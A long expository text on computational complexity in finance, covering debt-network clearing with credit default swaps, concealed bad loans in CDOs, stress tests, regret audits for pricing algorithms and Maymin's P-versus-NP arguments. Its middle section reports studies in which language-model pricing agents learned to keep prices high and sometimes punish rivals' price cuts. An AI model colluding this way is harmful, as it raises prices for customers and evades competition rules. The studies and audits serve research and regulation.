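Suppose at first that every bank pays in full. A would have $10 million of its own, $50 million from B and $30 million from C. That is $90 million, so A defaults. B now has $5 million plus the $90 million from A, which is less than the $100 million it owes, so B defaults too. This in turn reduces what A receives. If $a$ and $b$ are the two banks' recovery rates, then

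$$100a = 10 + 50b + 30, \qquad 100b = 5 + 100a.$$

The solution is $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.9$. C receives $45 million from B and can pay the $30 million it owes, so there are no more defaults and the calculation ends.

This method works for any network of ordinary debts. A default can only reduce what other banks receive, so the method adds banks to the list of defaulters and never removes them. With $n$ banks, it solves at most $n$ systems of linear equations. For a hundred banks, it therefore checks at most a hundred of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible sets of defaulters. Rogers and Veraart showed in 2013 that it also works when defaulting banks lose part of their assets to bankruptcy costs.

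### When one bank's default is another's income

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays its holder if a third party fails to pay its debts. A $2 million CDS on a bank that pays 75% of its debts pays out $500,000. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) studies networks in which banks hold these contracts on one another. In these networks, a bank can gain enough from another's default to come off the list of defaulters, so the method above no longer works.

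Suppose banks U and V have no cash and each owe $1 million to outside creditors. U holds a $2 million CDS on V, and V holds a $1 million CDS on U. The insurer that sold both can always pay. If U pays nothing, V collects $1 million and pays its debts in full, so U collects nothing and can't pay its own creditors. If V pays nothing, U collects $2 million and pays in full, so V collects nothing. Both outcomes satisfy every contract, and no outcome in between does. If V paid 60%, for example, U would collect $800,000 and pay 80%, which would leave V with only $200,000. An auditor can prove that one of the banks will pay nothing, but the contracts don't determine which.

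With bankruptcy costs, there may be no consistent outcome. Suppose three banks each owe $1 million, have no cash, and hold a $2 million CDS on the next bank in a ring. A bank that defaults loses half its assets. If the next bank pays half its debts or less, the holder collects at least $1 million and pays in full. If the next bank pays more than half, the holder collects less than $1 million, defaults, and pays less than half. Banks that pay in full would therefore have to alternate with banks that pay less than half, which is impossible in a ring of three. Without bankruptcy costs, this network has a solution, in which every bank pays two-thirds of its debts.

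Schuldenzucker and colleagues built logic circuits from small networks like these. A pair like U and V stores a true-or-false value. A bank that owes $1 million and holds a $2 million CDS on each of two others fails if both of them pay in full and survives if either pays nothing, so it acts as a NAND gate. A final component, similar to the ring, has no solution when the circuit's output is false. Deciding whether a network with bankruptcy costs has any solution is therefore NP-complete. This is true even if the algorithm only has to distinguish networks with an exact solution from those without an approximate one.

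Without bankruptcy costs, a fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution as long as every bank has some cash or some ordinary debt. Finding an approximate solution is PPAD-complete for some small constant error, and so is just finding a consistent list of defaulting banks. Deciding whether a particular bank defaults in some solution is NP-complete. *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks* (Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby, 2024) proves that if the answer has to be exact, deciding whether a bank can avoid default is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

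A proposed set of recovery rates, like market-clearing prices, is easy to check, so it can serve as a certificate. But in the network of U and V, a valid certificate could show V paying its debts in full just before V collapses.

### How much error makes clearing easy?

The 2017 result gave no figure for the error $E$, the most by which each bank's stated recovery rate may differ from the rate its assets imply. Explicit figures became possible after *PURE-CIRCUIT* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) introduced the three-valued circuit problem that also underlies the results on Fisher markets. In *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives*, Ioannidis, de Keijzer and Ventre (2023) proved that finding recovery rates is PPAD-hard for errors up to about 0.048, and they later raised this bound to 0.067. At $E = 1/2$ the task is trivial, because a forecaster can state 50% for every bank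 that isn't certain to pay in full.

At the end of October 2026, Čertík (2026), in *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, closed most of the remaining gap.

| Networks without bankruptcy costs | PPAD-hard for errors below | Polynomial time for errors above |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2530 | 0.2834 |
| Those where CDS sellers can always pay | 0.1577 | 0.1716 |

Čertík's algorithm gives each bank an interval of possible recovery rates, which starts as $[E, 1-E]$. In each round, it computes the range of rates that a bank could have, given the other banks' intervals. If that range is no wider than $2E$, the algorithm fixes the bank's rate at a value within $E$ of every rate in the range. Otherwise, it shrinks the bank's interval. Above the thresholds in the table, the number of rounds depends only on $E$, not on the number of banks.

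These errors are too large for most purposes. With $E = 0.3$, a forecast could show a bank paying anything from 30% to 90% of its debts when its assets imply 60%. It could also show a bank with ample assets paying only 70%. Dohn and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which a bank whose assets are at least $1+E$ times its debts must be shown paying in full. They proved that computing such a forecast is hard for errors up to about 0.101. Čertík extended this to every error below 1, so allowing a larger error doesn't help if the forecast must show clearly solvent banks paying in full.

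Limiting the number of contracts makes the problem easier. In October 2026 Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos gave a polynomial-time algorithm that meets the stricter standard with an error of 1/5, for networks where each bank in the core has no cash, owes one unit, and holds at most two CDSs of one unit each. For a similar class, Čertík found that an exact solution takes linear time if each bank holds only one CDS, but that the problem is PPAD-complete for errors below 1/9 if each holds two. At an error of 1/3, the problem is easy when banks hold up to five CDSs and PPAD-complete when they may hold six.

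All these hardness results assume only P ≠ NP or P ≠ PPAD, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect them.

### Which contracts keep clearing easy

Clearing is also easy if banks use CDSs only as insurance on loans they have made. Suppose a bank has lent V $1 million and holds a $1 million CDS on V. When V repays less, the CDS pays more, but the increase never exceeds the bank's loss on the loan. The bank therefore can't gain when V repays less, so a fall in one bank's recovery rate can't raise another's.

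A forecaster can then start by assuming that every bank pays in full and keep recalculating the rates. In each round, either the rates are accurate to within $\varepsilon$ or at least one falls by $\varepsilon$. Since no rate can fall below zero, $n$ banks need at most $n/\varepsilon$ rounds. For 100 banks and an error of 1%, that is at most 10,000 rounds of simple arithmetic.

A CDS without a matching loan is called naked. The easy case extends to networks with naked CDSs, as long as none of them is part of a loop of banks that depend on one another. In the network of U and V, both CDSs are naked and form a loop.

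Reforms after the 2008 crisis mostly tried to make CDS sellers safer, for example by routing contracts through a well-funded central institution. Schuldenzucker and colleagues point out that safer sellers don't remove the computational problem, because the sellers in their hard networks can always pay. They expect capital requirements wouldn't remove it either. Banning naked CDSs would remove it, and the European Union adopted such a ban in 2011 for CDSs on government debt. A general ban would be drastic, since a New York insurance regulator once estimated that 80% of all CDSs were naked.

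Real networks may be easier to clear than the circuits of banks in the proofs. Schuldenzucker and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose optimisation software was effective at clearing. Their results also depend on every contract falling due at the same time, and probably don't apply to networks where debts and CDSs mature on different dates.

### Hiding bad loans in plain sight

In the networks above, the auditor knows what every asset is worth. But sellers of loans often know more than buyers, which can stop trade. If a working used car is worth $1,000 and a fifth of used cars are worthless "lemons", a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of working cars may then refuse to sell, leaving only lemons on the market.

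Collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) can reduce this problem for loans. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, and sells a "senior" claim to the first $80 million. The buyer loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If each defaults independently with probability 10%, the chance of a loss is about 0.08%. The bank keeps the riskier remainder, so a buyer has less reason to worry about exactly how good the mortgages are.

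But a large bank sells many CDOs and can choose which loans go into each. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; argument first published in 2010) shows how the bank could use this choice to cheat buyers who see the make-up of every pool. The loans come in classes, such as mortgages from one region to people with similar credit scores. In the simplest version, loans in good classes default half the time, loans in bad classes always default, and only the seller knows which classes are bad.

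Suppose each pool holds 400 loans from different classes and pays a fixed amount unless more than 230 default. If all the loans are good, about 200 default, give or take 10, and the pool fails only about 0.1% of the time. If the seller replaces 60 of them (15% of the pool) with bad loans, the expected number of defaults rises to 230 and the chance of failure rises to nearly half. In general, for a pool of $D$ loans, a small multiple of $\sqrt{D}$ bad ones is enough, because random variation in the number of defaults is proportional to $\sqrt{D}$.

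The portfolio can be represented as a graph that links each pool to the classes it draws on. Loading some pools with bad loans creates a dense subgraph, which is a group of pools and a group of classes with unusually many links between them. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group of classes, but if 200 of 10,000 classes might be bad, there are about $10^{424}$ groups to check.

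The table shows how much the bad loans cost buyers in this model, ignoring constant factors. The model has $N$ classes, of which $n$ are bad on average, and $M$ pools of $D$ loans each, with $N$ between $M$ and $M\sqrt{D}$.

| What the bank sells | Buyer who can rule out loaded pools | Buyer who can't |
|---|---|---|
| The loans themselves | $n$ | $n$ |
| All-or-nothing claims, as in the example | $nN/(M\sqrt{D})$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
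| Ordinary senior claims | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |

With all-or-nothing claims, a buyer who can't detect loading is worse off than if she had bought the loans directly. Ordinary senior claims, which are more common, still protect her, but much less than they would if she could check the pools. The effect is largest for CDOs made out of other CDOs, where an all-or-nothing product can lose almost all its value.

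### Is the loading really undetectable?

The argument relies on the planted dense subgraph assumption. In an honest portfolio, each of the $M$ pools draws on $D$ random classes. In a tampered one, the seller secretly picks $m$ pools and $2n$ classes, and each of those pools takes $d$ of its classes from the secret group. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two kinds of portfolio apart noticeably better than by guessing, when $m$ and $n$ are not too small, $d$ is about $\sqrt{D}$, and

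$$\frac{md^2}{n} \ll D\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}.$$

Simple tests can expose a seller who is too greedy. Suppose there are 1,000 pools of 400 loans, 10,000 classes and 200 bad classes, and the seller packs all the bad loans into 133 pools. Two loaded pools have about 30 classes in common, compared with about 16 for two honest ones, so comparing every pair of pools would easily reveal the loading. Arora and colleagues chose their condition to defeat this test and several stronger ones, including the algorithm in *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010). But the condition concerns how the quantities grow, so it doesn't show how many pools a bank of a particular size could load without being caught.

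This assumption is about random portfolios rather than the worst case, and P ≠ NP is not known to imply it. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Densest k-Subgraph* (2023) later supported it by showing the limits of one powerful family of algorithms, but this is only modest evidence that detection remains infeasible. Researchers had also derived the worst-case hardness of a related problem from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false, though its refutation doesn't provide a fast way to find loaded pools.

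When the argument first appeared, one objection was that computers often solve NP-hard problems in practice. Healthy Algorithms' *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge* replies that the argument's hardness assumption isn't about worst cases. This answers the general objection but leaves open whether portfolios of realistic size are large enough for loading to stay hidden. Zuckerman's *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) also objects that the argument needs each asset to appear in several derivatives. An ordinary mortgage usually doesn't, but CDSs and classes of similar mortgages often do.

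It is also unclear whether this kind of cheating has ever happened. The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes a 2010 case in which US regulators accused Goldman Sachs of letting an investor who was betting against mortgages help select bad ones for a derivative called Abacus. Two banks that bought it lost almost $1 billion. But the buyers didn't know how Goldman had selected the assets, so the alleged scheme didn't depend on a hard computation.

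Tampering can be hard to prove even after the loans have defaulted, so historical records may never settle the question. If every bad loan defaults, the bad classes are obvious afterwards. But if default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in bad ones, half of the good classes look just like bad ones. Arora and colleagues show that in a variant of their model, finding the loaded pools afterwards can be as hard as a similar search beforehand.

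### Pools that a buyer can check

An honest seller can't easily prove that her graph contains no dense subgraph, because nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of this. Drawing the pools at random doesn't solve the problem if the seller controls the randomness. If she derived the random numbers from the current time, for example, she could keep trying until she got a draw that suited her. Arora and colleagues suggest using random numbers from a trusted public authority.

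Zuckerman's solution is to fix the graph in advance. A regulator would publish one that provably has no dense subgraphs, and sellers would have to build their pools from it. Sellers could still decide which loan goes in which position, but no arrangement would concentrate the bad loans much. A buyer would only need to compare the pools with the published graph, which takes almost no computation.

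The method uses expander graphs, in which the members of any small group of assets have few pools in common. Suppose each asset appears in $d$ pools, and any group of $k$ assets, up to some maximum size, together appears in at least $(d - \Delta)k$ different pools. Zuckerman proved that the seller's choice of positions can then change the total value of the senior claims by at most a fraction $2\Delta/d$ of the most that the bad assets could conceivably cost. With $d = 20$ and $\Delta = 1$, the limit is 10%.

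This guarantee needs no hardness assumption, and it allows for defaults that depend on shared conditions such as the state of the economy. But it requires the number of bad assets to be small compared with the number of pools. It also limits only the harm from clever placement, so a buyer still loses money if more of the assets are bad than she expected.

### What a stress test can establish

Supervisors such as the European Central Bank use stress tests to find out how banks would cope with events like a deep recession. Schuldenzucker and colleagues noted in 2019 that official tests still assessed banks one at a time, but that supervisors were starting to model how losses spread. One European Central Bank framework covered 144 banks and used a model very similar to clearing, solved many thousands of times for different random shocks.

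This is feasible for ordinary debts. If banks also hold naked CDSs on one another, even a single scenario may be infeasible to clear, or may have several solutions. A cautious supervisor would ask whether an important bank fails in any of the solutions, which is the NP-complete question. Software that returns only one solution per scenario could miss the failure every time.

Choosing which scenarios to test is a separate problem. For a related model, *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2015) shows that finding the most damaging way to divide a given total loss among banks is computationally hard. Even if the loss is split equally among ten banks out of 100, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. A network that withstands a few thousand random scenarios could still fail disastrously in one of the others.

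Loaded derivatives could pass for the same reason. If exactly the bad classes defaulted in a scenario, an unusual number of pools would fail, which would expose the seller. But under the assumption that planted dense subgraphs are hard to detect, supervisors can't always find the most damaging group of classes quickly, because a method that did so would also detect those subgraphs. If 200 of the 10,000 classes were chosen at random to default, only about eight loans in each pool of 400 would default, whether or not the seller had loaded the pool.

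For a network with CDSs, a supervisor can at least calculate a lower limit on what each bank will pay. She assumes that every CDS a bank holds pays nothing and that every CDS it has sold pays the maximum. Starting with every bank paying nothing, she then recalculates the recovery rates repeatedly. The results of each round are no higher than the true rates in any solution, so a bank that reaches 100% pays in full in every solution. The test takes little computation, but a bank that needs a CDS payout to survive will fail it even if the payout is certain.

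## Pricing agents and tests for collusion

The outcome of a market run by pricing agents is easy to see because prices are public, unlike in a debt network, where the outcome is hard to work out even though everyone can read the contracts. It is harder to tell whether agents that charge high prices are colluding, which is what competition authorities want to know. The leading proposal is to audit each seller's price history for regret. The audit takes very little computation, but it requires a lot of data and a good estimate of the seller's costs, and one seller passing the audit doesn't show that the market is competitive.

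### Agents that keep prices high

Economists usually define collusion by how firms would react to a price cut. A cartel lasts because each member expects the others to punish it for undercutting them, typically by cutting their own prices until cheating is no longer profitable.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied pricing agents that used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price. The agents consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

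Q-learners need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them easily, so it was unclear whether firms would ever use them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested GPT-4 agents in the same market. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. The Nash equilibrium price of a single round is about $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge about $1.92. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' last 100 prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

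Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. One told agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but the prompt about profitability led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, the researchers went back to 1,008 points in these runs and replaced an agent's notes with each of three warnings about price wars. The agent's next price rose by an average of about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Concern about price wars in the agents' notes therefore explains some of the high prices, though perhaps not much. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

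### Would anyone punish a price cut?

High prices can come from collusion, but also from agents that misjudge demand or follow a crude rule. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) tested directly whether agents punish price cuts. Tran and Yu copied a market in the middle of a run, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the copy and the original. Both used the same random seeds, so any difference came from the cut, apart from small inconsistencies in how the models run.

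Suppose both firms in the market above charge $2 and there are 100 potential customers per round. Each firm earns about $33 per round. If one firm cuts its price to $1.80, it earns $42 in that round. If its rival ignores the cut, the first firm has gained $9 and can go back to $2. If the rival instead charges $1.80 in the next round, just as the first firm returns to $2, the first firm earns only $24 and loses slightly more than it gained.

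Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different rivals. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | What the agent learned | Price against its own copy | Answer to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed markup | Close to competitive | None |
| One that copies the agent's last price | Keep prices high | About $2 | None, in all three training runs |
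| One that often undercuts | Copy the rival's last price | About $2 in the main run | Matched it and made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs |

The agents in the last two rows could charge the same prices and earn the same profits, about 1.5 times the competitive level, so a regulator who looked only at these couldn't tell which pair would punish cheating. The punishment was also weak, since price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable when the rival matched them, though cuts of 20% lost money.

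A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival and earned the agent more than matching the rival's cuts. But in each training run the agent tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses, so training had little to reinforce. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the agents learned to wage price wars, though mostly in situations similar to the forced ones.

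Language models without this training rarely punished price cuts. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other models sometimes wrote about price wars or retaliation but didn't retaliate, so an agent's notes are weak evidence of what it would do.

### How fragile the high prices are

Most early experiments paired identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the agents, using models based on DeepSeek-R1. A "patient" agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long horizon.

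| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between agents usually lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices further, and prices fell only when a fourth and fifth were added. A regulator therefore can't assume that a market is safe just because its sellers use different models or because it has more than two sellers.

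Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms in every pairing, including each against itself. One of them, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, though some took millions of rounds to get there.

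Language-model agents set different prices depending on how they were deployed. Agents that saw the raw history of both firms' prices and set one price per round kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose a probability for each price every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices. An auditor who inspected only the model and the prompt could miss such a difference.

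### Looking for regret in a price history

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that examines a pricing agent's record, without looking at how the agent works. A seller passes if its prices were close to the most profitable ones, given what its rivals were charging at the time. A cartel member fails because it keeps its price high when undercutting its rivals would have increased its immediate profit.

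The audit uses calibrated regret, which is stricter than the regret defined at the start. It measures how much more the seller would have earned per round by replacing each price it used with some other price, where the replacement can be different for each price. If the seller charged $p_t$ in round $t$, has unit cost $c$, and would have sold $x_t(p)$ at price $p$, its calibrated regret is

$$\max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big],$$

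where $\sigma$ is a rule such as "whenever you charged $10, charge $8 instead".

Suppose a shop sells phone chargers that cost it $4 each, and it can price them at $6, $8 or $10. On busy days, the shop and its only rival both charge $10 and split 100 customers evenly.

| Days | Price charged | Sales at $6 | Sales at $8 | Sales at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five busy days | $10 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
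| Five quiet days | $6 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

The shop earned $300 on each busy day and $120 on each quiet one, or $2,100 in total. The best single price for all ten days was $8, which would have earned $2,000, so the shop has no regret by the ordinary measure. But it could have earned $360 on each busy day by charging $8, so its calibrated regret is $300 over ten days, or $30 a day.

Ordinary regret misses this because the shop gains so much from knowing which days are busy. It can also miss high prices when sellers have no private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proved that two such sellers can both have low ordinary regret while charging more than the competitive price a large share of the time.

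### When the auditor doesn't know the costs

The shop might claim that its chargers cost more than $4. If each charger cost $c$ dollars, charging $8 instead of $10 would have raised the shop's profit by $220 - 40c$ dollars on each busy day. The gain disappears once $c$ reaches $5.50. If the cost were above $5.60, the $6 price on quiet days would have been too low. So the shop's prices look optimal at any cost between $5.50 and $5.60.

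The regulator sets a range of plausible costs, and the auditor gives the seller the benefit of the doubt by using the cost in that range at which the seller's regret is lowest. If the range is $3 to $4, the shop's regret is $30 a day. If the range is $3 to $6, its regret is zero and it passes. This cost is easy to find because regret is a convex, piecewise linear function of cost.

The refined audit came with a simulation of this problem. Two Q-learners with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the most profitable equilibrium had prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.30 plausible.

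### Data the audit needs

The table for the charger shop shows sales at prices the shop didn't charge. Real records don't contain these sales, so the auditor has to estimate them. To make that possible, the seller's algorithm must at least occasionally choose its prices at random, and it must log the probabilities it used along with each price and the resulting sales.

Suppose the shop charges $10 with probability 90% on busy days, and $6 and $8 with probability 5% each. When it charges $8 and sells 90 chargers, the auditor records $90/0.05 = 1{,}800$ sales at $8. On all other busy days the auditor records zero. These numbers average 90, but they vary so much that the auditor needs a long record to get a reliable estimate.

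The auditor therefore adds an error margin to the estimated regret, and the seller passes if the sum is at most $2r$, where $r$ is the regret the regulator is willing to tolerate. Let $k$ be the number of possible prices, $\bar p$ the highest price, $\underline\pi$ the smallest probability the algorithm gives any price, and $1-\alpha$ the confidence level. Measuring regret per potential customer, Hartline and colleagues proved that the audit is accurate if the number of rounds is at least

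$$T = 2\ln\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

For the charger shop, with a tolerance of 10 cents per potential customer and 95% confidence, this comes to about 470 million rounds. A platform whose agent drew a million prices a day would collect that many in about 15 months, but a corner shop would never collect enough. If the smallest probability were 1% instead of 5%, the test would need 23 times as many rounds.

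The number of rounds given by the formula is always enough, but a better analysis might show that far fewer will do. Under the current formula, even quite large experiments are too short. The simulation of Q-learners ran for a million rounds and compared the estimates with the threshold without including the formal error margin. At the rate those agents experimented, that margin would have been about 150, on prices below 1, so no agent could have passed.

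The original audit also required the algorithm to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. The refined version drops this requirement and makes the most pessimistic assumption about any untested price. Since sales can't rise when the price does, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did test. If the seller tested no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

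This hardly affects a seller who always charges $2.99 and never $3.00. It is much harder on a seller who rarely tries other prices. If the charger shop only ever charged $6 on quiet days, the auditor would assume that it could have sold 60 chargers at $10, and would count $240 of regret per quiet day even though $6 was in fact the best price. The seller must produce data to show otherwise.

Language-model agents that name a single price, like those of Fish and colleagues, don't log probabilities. An auditor could estimate them from the prices in nearby rounds if the agent's behaviour changes slowly enough, but Hartline and colleagues leave open how to test whether the behaviour changes that slowly.

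### What a pass certifies

A pass certifies, at the chosen confidence level, that for at least one plausible value of the seller's cost, the seller couldn't have gained much by systematically replacing its prices with others while its rivals' prices stayed the same. The result covers only the recorded period. A third party can quickly recheck it from the log, so the audit produces a certificate in the sense used here, provided the log is accurate.

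If all sellers have low calibrated regret at their true costs, their prices form an approximate correlated equilibrium. When the cheapest seller gets every customer, no seller can earn more than the margin from a single price step in an exact correlated equilibrium, as Bichler and colleagues note. But if only one seller has low regret, prices can still be close to a monopolist's.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves this for two sellers. Suppose production is free, customers will pay up to $1, and the cheaper seller gets all of them. Seller B draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round. It charges $1 with probability 37%, and otherwise a price between 37 cents and $1, so that its chance of charging at least $q$ is $0.37/q$ for any $q$ in that range. Seller A then earns an average of 37 cents per customer at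 any price in the range. A therefore loses nothing by charging just under $1, and B can adjust the distribution slightly to make that A's best choice.

B also earns 37 cents on average, so customers pay about 74 cents, whereas full competition would have brought the price close to zero. A has no regret and passes the audit. B never reacts to A's prices, so its strategy involves no threats.

Hartline and colleagues reply that the regulator should audit B as well. B could have earned almost $1 instead of 37 cents by charging slightly less than A in every round, so it would fail the audit by a wide margin. This answers the objection if every seller has to take the audit. But B's lottery may still be its most profitable plan, because A would respond to constant undercutting by cutting its own price. The rule would therefore forbid some conduct that involves neither a threat nor a mistake.

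Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, show that tests of a single agent's prices or regret miss some coordinated conduct.

A seller who isn't colluding can also fail the audit because its algorithm is bad. Hartline and colleagues think this is acceptable, since good algorithms are readily available and a firm has no legitimate reason to use one that loses money. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes it as an advantage that the audit identifies both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and sellers whose algorithms learn to retaliate.

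A regulator who needs to tell these cases apart could use Tran and Yu's test, which forces one agent to cut its price and shows whether its rival would punish the cut. A regret audit wouldn't distinguish their two high-price pairs. With enough data, it would flag both, because either agent in each pair could have raised its profit from $33 to $42 by cutting its price to $1.80 while its rival stayed at $2. However, Tran and Yu's test requires a copy of the market and its agents, or a realistic replica, and a one-round cut won't expose an agent that punishes only repeated cuts.

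### What the law asks for

Hartline and colleagues explain that, at the start of 2025, US courts generally required proof of an agreement between sellers under the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law. Firms that kept prices high only by anticipating one another's reactions weren't breaking the law. A court could infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but parallel prices weren't enough without other evidence that tended to rule out independent decisions.

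One reason for this rule is that judges didn't see how they could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. The regret audit may solve this problem, because a seller can meet its standard whatever its competitors do. But a failed audit doesn't prove an agreement, because agents can learn to charge high prices without one.

The US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential data and align their rents. The evidence for such a claim is about who gave which data to whom, so a plaintiff doesn't have to show how the algorithm would respond to a price cut. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data access as support for the theory behind the case.

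San Francisco went further in 2024 and banned the use of algorithms to set rents. Lawyers call this a per se rule, which prohibits a practice whether or not it caused harm in the particular case. Proof that a landlord used such an algorithm is enough to establish a violation. Hartline and colleagues suggest a per se rule for pricing algorithms in general, under which failing the regret audit would itself be the violation. Courts could still examine a market's circumstances to decide which costs are plausible.

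### Does competition depend on P ≠ NP?

The regret audit avoids hard computations, but colluding firms may have to perform some. Maymin (2026), in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP*, argues that the difficulty of these computations keeps markets competitive.

In Maymin's model, a cartel has to find the most profitable joint prices, detect cheating and choose a punishment. Firms see all prices and sales after each round but not the state of demand, so they may be unable to tell whether unusual sales result from cheating or a change in demand. Maymin proves that all three tasks are NP-hard in general. If P = NP, sufficiently patient firms could do all three and sustain a cartel. If P ≠ NP, he argues, cheating goes undetected, threats of punishment are not credible, and prices fall to the competitive level.

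The second half of the argument also requires a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is that no fast method can detect cheating noticeably better than a coin flip under the demand conditions that actually arise. NP-hardness doesn't imply this, because it concerns only the worst case. Maymin argues that the assumption holds for almost all markets, but he relies on a claim about easy cases that his proof of NP-hardness doesn't establish. If P ≠ NP but typical cases are easy, the theorem doesn't establish whether firms compete, so the "if and only if" doesn't follow.

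A more basic problem with the detection task is that firms can detect a cheat by looking at prices. To prove that the task is hard, Maymin turns a logical formula into a market with one firm for each condition in the formula. Each possible state of demand sets the formula's variables to true or false, and a firm sells extra if its condition holds. Deciding whether any state of demand explains high sales at every firm is then as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. But the cartel in this market has agreed that all firms charge the same fixed price, and everyone can see the prices, so a firm only has to check whether anybody charged something else. With 1,000 firms, that takes 1,000 comparisons.

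The main theorem has the same gap. It defines the cartel's target as one fixed set of prices that maximises expected joint profit, so any departure from those prices is visible. Secret discounts by firms could make detection difficult, but the model would then have to drop its assumption that everyone observes prices.

Firms also don't need to find the most profitable joint prices, which may be NP-hard, because many other prices would still earn more than competition does. Maymin himself argues that NP-hardness doesn't prevent approximate collusion if firms are patient and detect cheating with any fixed probability above one half. His claim covers only markets too complex for simple rules, such as matching the leader's price, to work. In a simple market, Tran and Yu's agents sustained high prices by copying one number.

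The theorem shows that a collusive equilibrium would exist if P = NP, but competitive pricing would also remain an equilibrium. Collusion wouldn't be guaranteed, because firms would still have to settle on one of them.

Maymin had argued in 2011 that markets are efficient, meaning that prices reflect all available information, if and only if P = NP. As he restates the argument, only traders who can solve NP-hard problems can find and remove every opportunity for riskless profit. He concludes from the two results that no market can be both efficient and competitive.

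Worst-case hardness is also too weak to support the 2011 argument. Even if P ≠ NP, the opportunities in a particular market could be easy to find, and traders could already have removed them. Either of Maymin's conclusions would need a proof that the problems are hard on real market data, and that they stay hard when a cartel or a trader accepts an approximate answer.

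## Course allocation and spectrum auctions: hard problems solved in practice

Some markets can't finish until a computer solves a problem that is hard in the worst case, so they show how much this hardness matters on real data. In these centrally cleared markets, participants send bids to one operator, which works out who gets what. Two of them, one for places on university courses and one for television channels, have produced good results. But in power station scheduling, two solutions can be almost equally good overall and still pay individual participants very different amounts.

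### Buying courses with fake money

The Wharton School has about 1,700 MBA students and up to 350 courses each semester. *Course Match* (Budish, Cachon and colleagues, 2017) describes the system the school has used to assign places since 2013. Students rate each course from 0 to 100, and can add or subtract points for taking two particular courses together. Each student gets a budget of fake money. The system looks for prices at which all students get the best schedule they can afford and no course is overfull.

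Eric Budish published the underlying theory, approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI), in 2011. The budgets can't be exactly equal. If two students with 100 tokens each want the last place on a course, both can afford it at any price up to 100, and neither can at a higher price. If one of them has 101 tokens, only that student can afford the place at a price of 100.5.

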